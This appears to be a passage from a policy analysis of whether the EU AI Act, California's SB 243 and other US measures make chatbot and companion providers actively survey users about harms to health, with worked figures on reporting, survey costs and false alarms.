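The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants. The provider (the company responsible for the system) must monitor it after release by "actively and systematically" collecting and analysing data on how it performs, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page.

A company could probably comply without asking its users anything, even though this sounds like active inquiry. The data have to show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include managing risks to health, but the article doesn't specify a survey or any other method. The Commission had the power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans until July, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed it to give companies more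 flexibility. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template, which could recommend a user survey but not require one.

A separate duty covers serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health, as Freshfields' *Commission launches consultation on serious AI incident reporting rules* (2025) explains. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death. The provider must then investigate.

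The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an "early warning system". But the reporting deadline runs from the day someone becomes aware of the incident, so a company that doesn't ask about harms may never learn of any it would have to report.

Reporting incidents one at a time also works better for some harms than for others. If a comparison with non-users suggested that a chatbot was causing some people to sleep less, the company still couldn't tell which users were sleeping less because of it, and few of their cases would be serious enough to report.

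#### Are companions and assistants high-risk?

AI companions mostly don't count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that the Act doesn't specifically classify language-based companions as high-risk. A companion could still qualify if its maker intended it to infer emotions from biometric data, such as a user's voice or their face on a video call. For example, a companion that inferred from a user's tone of voice that she was sad could be high-risk, but one that inferred it from her typed words would not be.

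A general assistant could qualify by a different route. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify it as high-risk if its maker presented it as suitable for almost anything and didn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted them. A companion built purely for romance wouldn't qualify this way. Nadia's assistant might, because an employer could use it to sort job applications, although that has nothing to do with her late nights.

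The European Commission published this draft for consultation in May 2026. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

#### How the dates moved

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that applying the rules without them could significantly raise companies' costs.

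*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* (ai-act-law.eu) shows that the delay covers the rules defining high-risk systems, but not the articles on monitoring and incidents. Those articles have formally applied since August 2026, but they appear to bind no one until the definition takes effect. Systems already on the market by the cut-off date are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company that keeps releasing new models may not stay exempt for long.

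#### The most advanced models

The EU already requires the companies behind the best-known chatbots to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk"; artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives OpenAI's o3 as an example. Providers have 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). A small company that builds a companion chatbot on someone else's model probably has no such duty of its own.

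The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to telling these providers to ask. It lists surveys and interviews with ordinary people among the ways to study how models affect them, including vulnerable groups, but companies can choose other methods from the list. For monitoring after release, the code gives 11 examples, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and searches of public forums, but none is a survey of a defined group of users. The monitoring also covers only systemic risks, so a company that didn't count lost friendships as a systemic risk would have no reason under the code to ask about them.

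### California and the states that followed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. That definition depends on what the chatbot can do, so it could include a general assistant like Nadia's. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, as well as some video game characters and smart speakers.

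From 1 July 2027, each operator must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report containing:

- the number of times it referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal thoughts expressed by users
- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with them.

The report may contain nothing else, so an operator that surveyed its users couldn't include the results. It also couldn't give its number of users, which is needed to turn the count into a rate. The count itself is ambiguous, because 1,000 referrals could mean 1,000 people referred once or 50 people referred 20 times each.

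The law also requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods". This might lead some to use a tested questionnaire, but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. A classifier with good supporting evidence might also meet the requirement.

The state will publish the data online, which could make a careful company look dangerous. For example, two AI companions might each have one million users, 1,000 of them in crisis. One company's classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, so it flags 5,895 people. The other's has 50% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, so it flags 1,499. If each flag produces one referral, the first company will report almost four times as many referrals as the second, even though it misses only 100 users in crisis and the second misses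 500.

An earlier version of the bill would have required regular audits by independent third parties, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the final law does not. An industry coalition led by the trade association TechNet opposed the bill. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support after other changes that industry had requested, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science.

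New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, but Mills Rodrigo notes that it lacks California's reporting requirements. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws. Several states, including Oregon and Washington, modelled their proposals on SB 243. JCOTS's list of features shared by most of these proposals includes reminders that the chatbot isn't human, crisis protocols and annual reports on safety and adverse incidents, but not routine questions to users about harm.

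### The FTC and the FDA

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure and monitor the negative effects of their AI companions, particularly on children and teenagers. The companies must answer the FTC, but they don't have to gather new information from users. The FTC could usefully learn that a company has never run a survey, but the orders wouldn't require the company to run one. JCOTS's August 2026 review lists the inquiry and mentions no findings from it.

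The FDA regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. In November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health, including how to monitor them once patients were using them. The committee only gives advice, but existing rules require makers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. The FDA can also order follow-up studies of certain devices.

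The maker of a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could therefore have to follow up with patients. The maker of a general assistant has no such duty if it doesn't claim a medical use, even if far more depressed people confide in the assistant. Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have banned AI systems designed for mental health treatment, but Mills Rodrigo notes that those bans don't cover general chatbots either. JCOTS argues that lawmakers shouldn't distinguish between products marketed as companions and chatbots that people happen to use for company, because the risks come from the same technology and design features.

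### Who is able to ask?

A company can contact a random sample of its current and former users, but outside researchers usually have neither the list of users nor the logs. They can recruit chatbot users through a survey panel but can't easily tell whether those people are typical of a product's users.

Researchers depend largely on donated logs of actual conversations. By June 2026, The Human Line Project had almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals, and Mills Rodrigo describes its collection of chat logs as the largest that isn't hidden inside a company. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified in favour of Washington's chatbot law, told Mills Rodrigo that he wished for "more data transparency from the big model companies".

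The EU code does give some outsiders access to models, but not to users. Companies that sign it promise independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could pose as Nadia in six months of invented conversations and see how the model replied, but couldn't learn from them how the real Nadia was sleeping.

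Independent researchers could survey users without seeing the user list. A company could send their questionnaire to a random sample of accounts, and the answers could go straight to the researchers. A rule could require just this, and let researchers see the chats only of users who separately agree.

### What lawmakers have proposed

Of the federal bills that JCOTS reviewed in August 2026, only the SAFE BOTs Act would clearly lead to active inquiry. It would direct the US health secretary to run a four-year study of the risks and benefits of chatbots for minors' mental health. The study would not cover adults like Nadia. The bill would also stop states from passing their own laws on the same matters, which could block stronger reporting rules while the study was under way. It had only been introduced in Congress, and no federal chatbot bill had become law.

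JCOTS's recommendations for Virginia would produce much better passive monitoring. Chatbots would need a clear way for users to report harmful conversations. Companies would send state health agencies an annual report on complaints, as well as reports of adverse incidents, including crisis referrals and inappropriate replies to people in crisis. The commission would check after a year whether the information was useful, which is sensible because California's counts may reveal little.

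Another recommendation is for the state to collect data from Virginia's local public mental health services on crises associated with digital harms. Asking every patient about chatbots would be active inquiry and wouldn't depend on a company's cooperation. If staff recorded chatbot use only when a patient mentioned it, the data would have the same gaps as the Danish notes.

### The case against making companies ask

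The EU delayed its high-risk rules partly because of cost, and a compulsory survey would add to that cost. For a common harm, though, a large company could easily afford the survey. Distinguishing a 12% rate of worse sleep from a 10% rate takes about 3,800 users and 3,800 non-users, which would cost $152,000 at an assumed $20 per completed questionnaire. At the same price, screening 50,000 people for a rare harm would cost $1 million, not including any interviews.

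A companion company with 2,000 users couldn't run either study, however much it spent. But if 20 small companies each got answers from 200 users, the 4,000 answers would be enough to look for worse sleep among users of small companion apps in general, though not to show which app was responsible. Regulators would also need staff to read the results, and JCOTS warns that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to implement an AI law.

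A survey about suicidal thoughts and broken relationships creates sensitive records that someone could leak or misuse. This privacy risk is a good reason to have an independent body collect the answers and give the regulator only totals, rather than let companies keep named answers. It is a weaker reason not to ask at all, because people can decline to answer a questionnaire, whereas a classifier may read their conversations without their noticing. Contacting people also requires the safeguards that a two-stage study would use.

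**False alarms.** Suppose a chatbot has no effect on any of 20 problems, and a regulator compares users with non-users on each one. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Accepting only a 0.25% chance of a false positive on each comparison would cut the chance of getting at least one to about 5%, but the survey would then miss more real differences. A regulator could instead name two or three main questions in advance and treat the rest as leads to investigate. For a harm as rare as psychosis, the rule would also have to require follow-up interviews, because careless answers would otherwise far outnumber real cases.

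The opposite error is just as likely. A company could satisfy a loosely worded rule by asking current users whether they had "had any problems", then publish the resulting low figure as evidence of safety. To prevent this, someone other than the companies would have to write the questions and choose who receives them.

A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to ask users about harm. A company that asks will find more harm than one that waits, and it may then face bad publicity, incident-reporting deadlines and lawsuits in which its own survey is evidence. Under SB 243, people injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000 per violation.

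This is a serious objection to relying on companies to volunteer, but it is also the best argument for a rule that applies to everyone. If every large company had to put the same questions to a random sample, none could look safer by not asking. Regulators could publish how many people each company asked, how many answered, and how many reported harm. JCOTS draws a similar lesson from social media, judging that voluntary commitments were largely ineffective and that a lack of public data delayed action.

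A common rule wouldn't remove the legal risk. The Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, but that doesn't stop a claimant from using the facts in the report. Lawmakers could prevent courts from treating the results of a required survey as proof of fault, but they would need to keep companies liable for ignoring what the survey found. Otherwise, a company could ask its users about harm every year, do nothing about the answers, and be safer from lawsuits than before.
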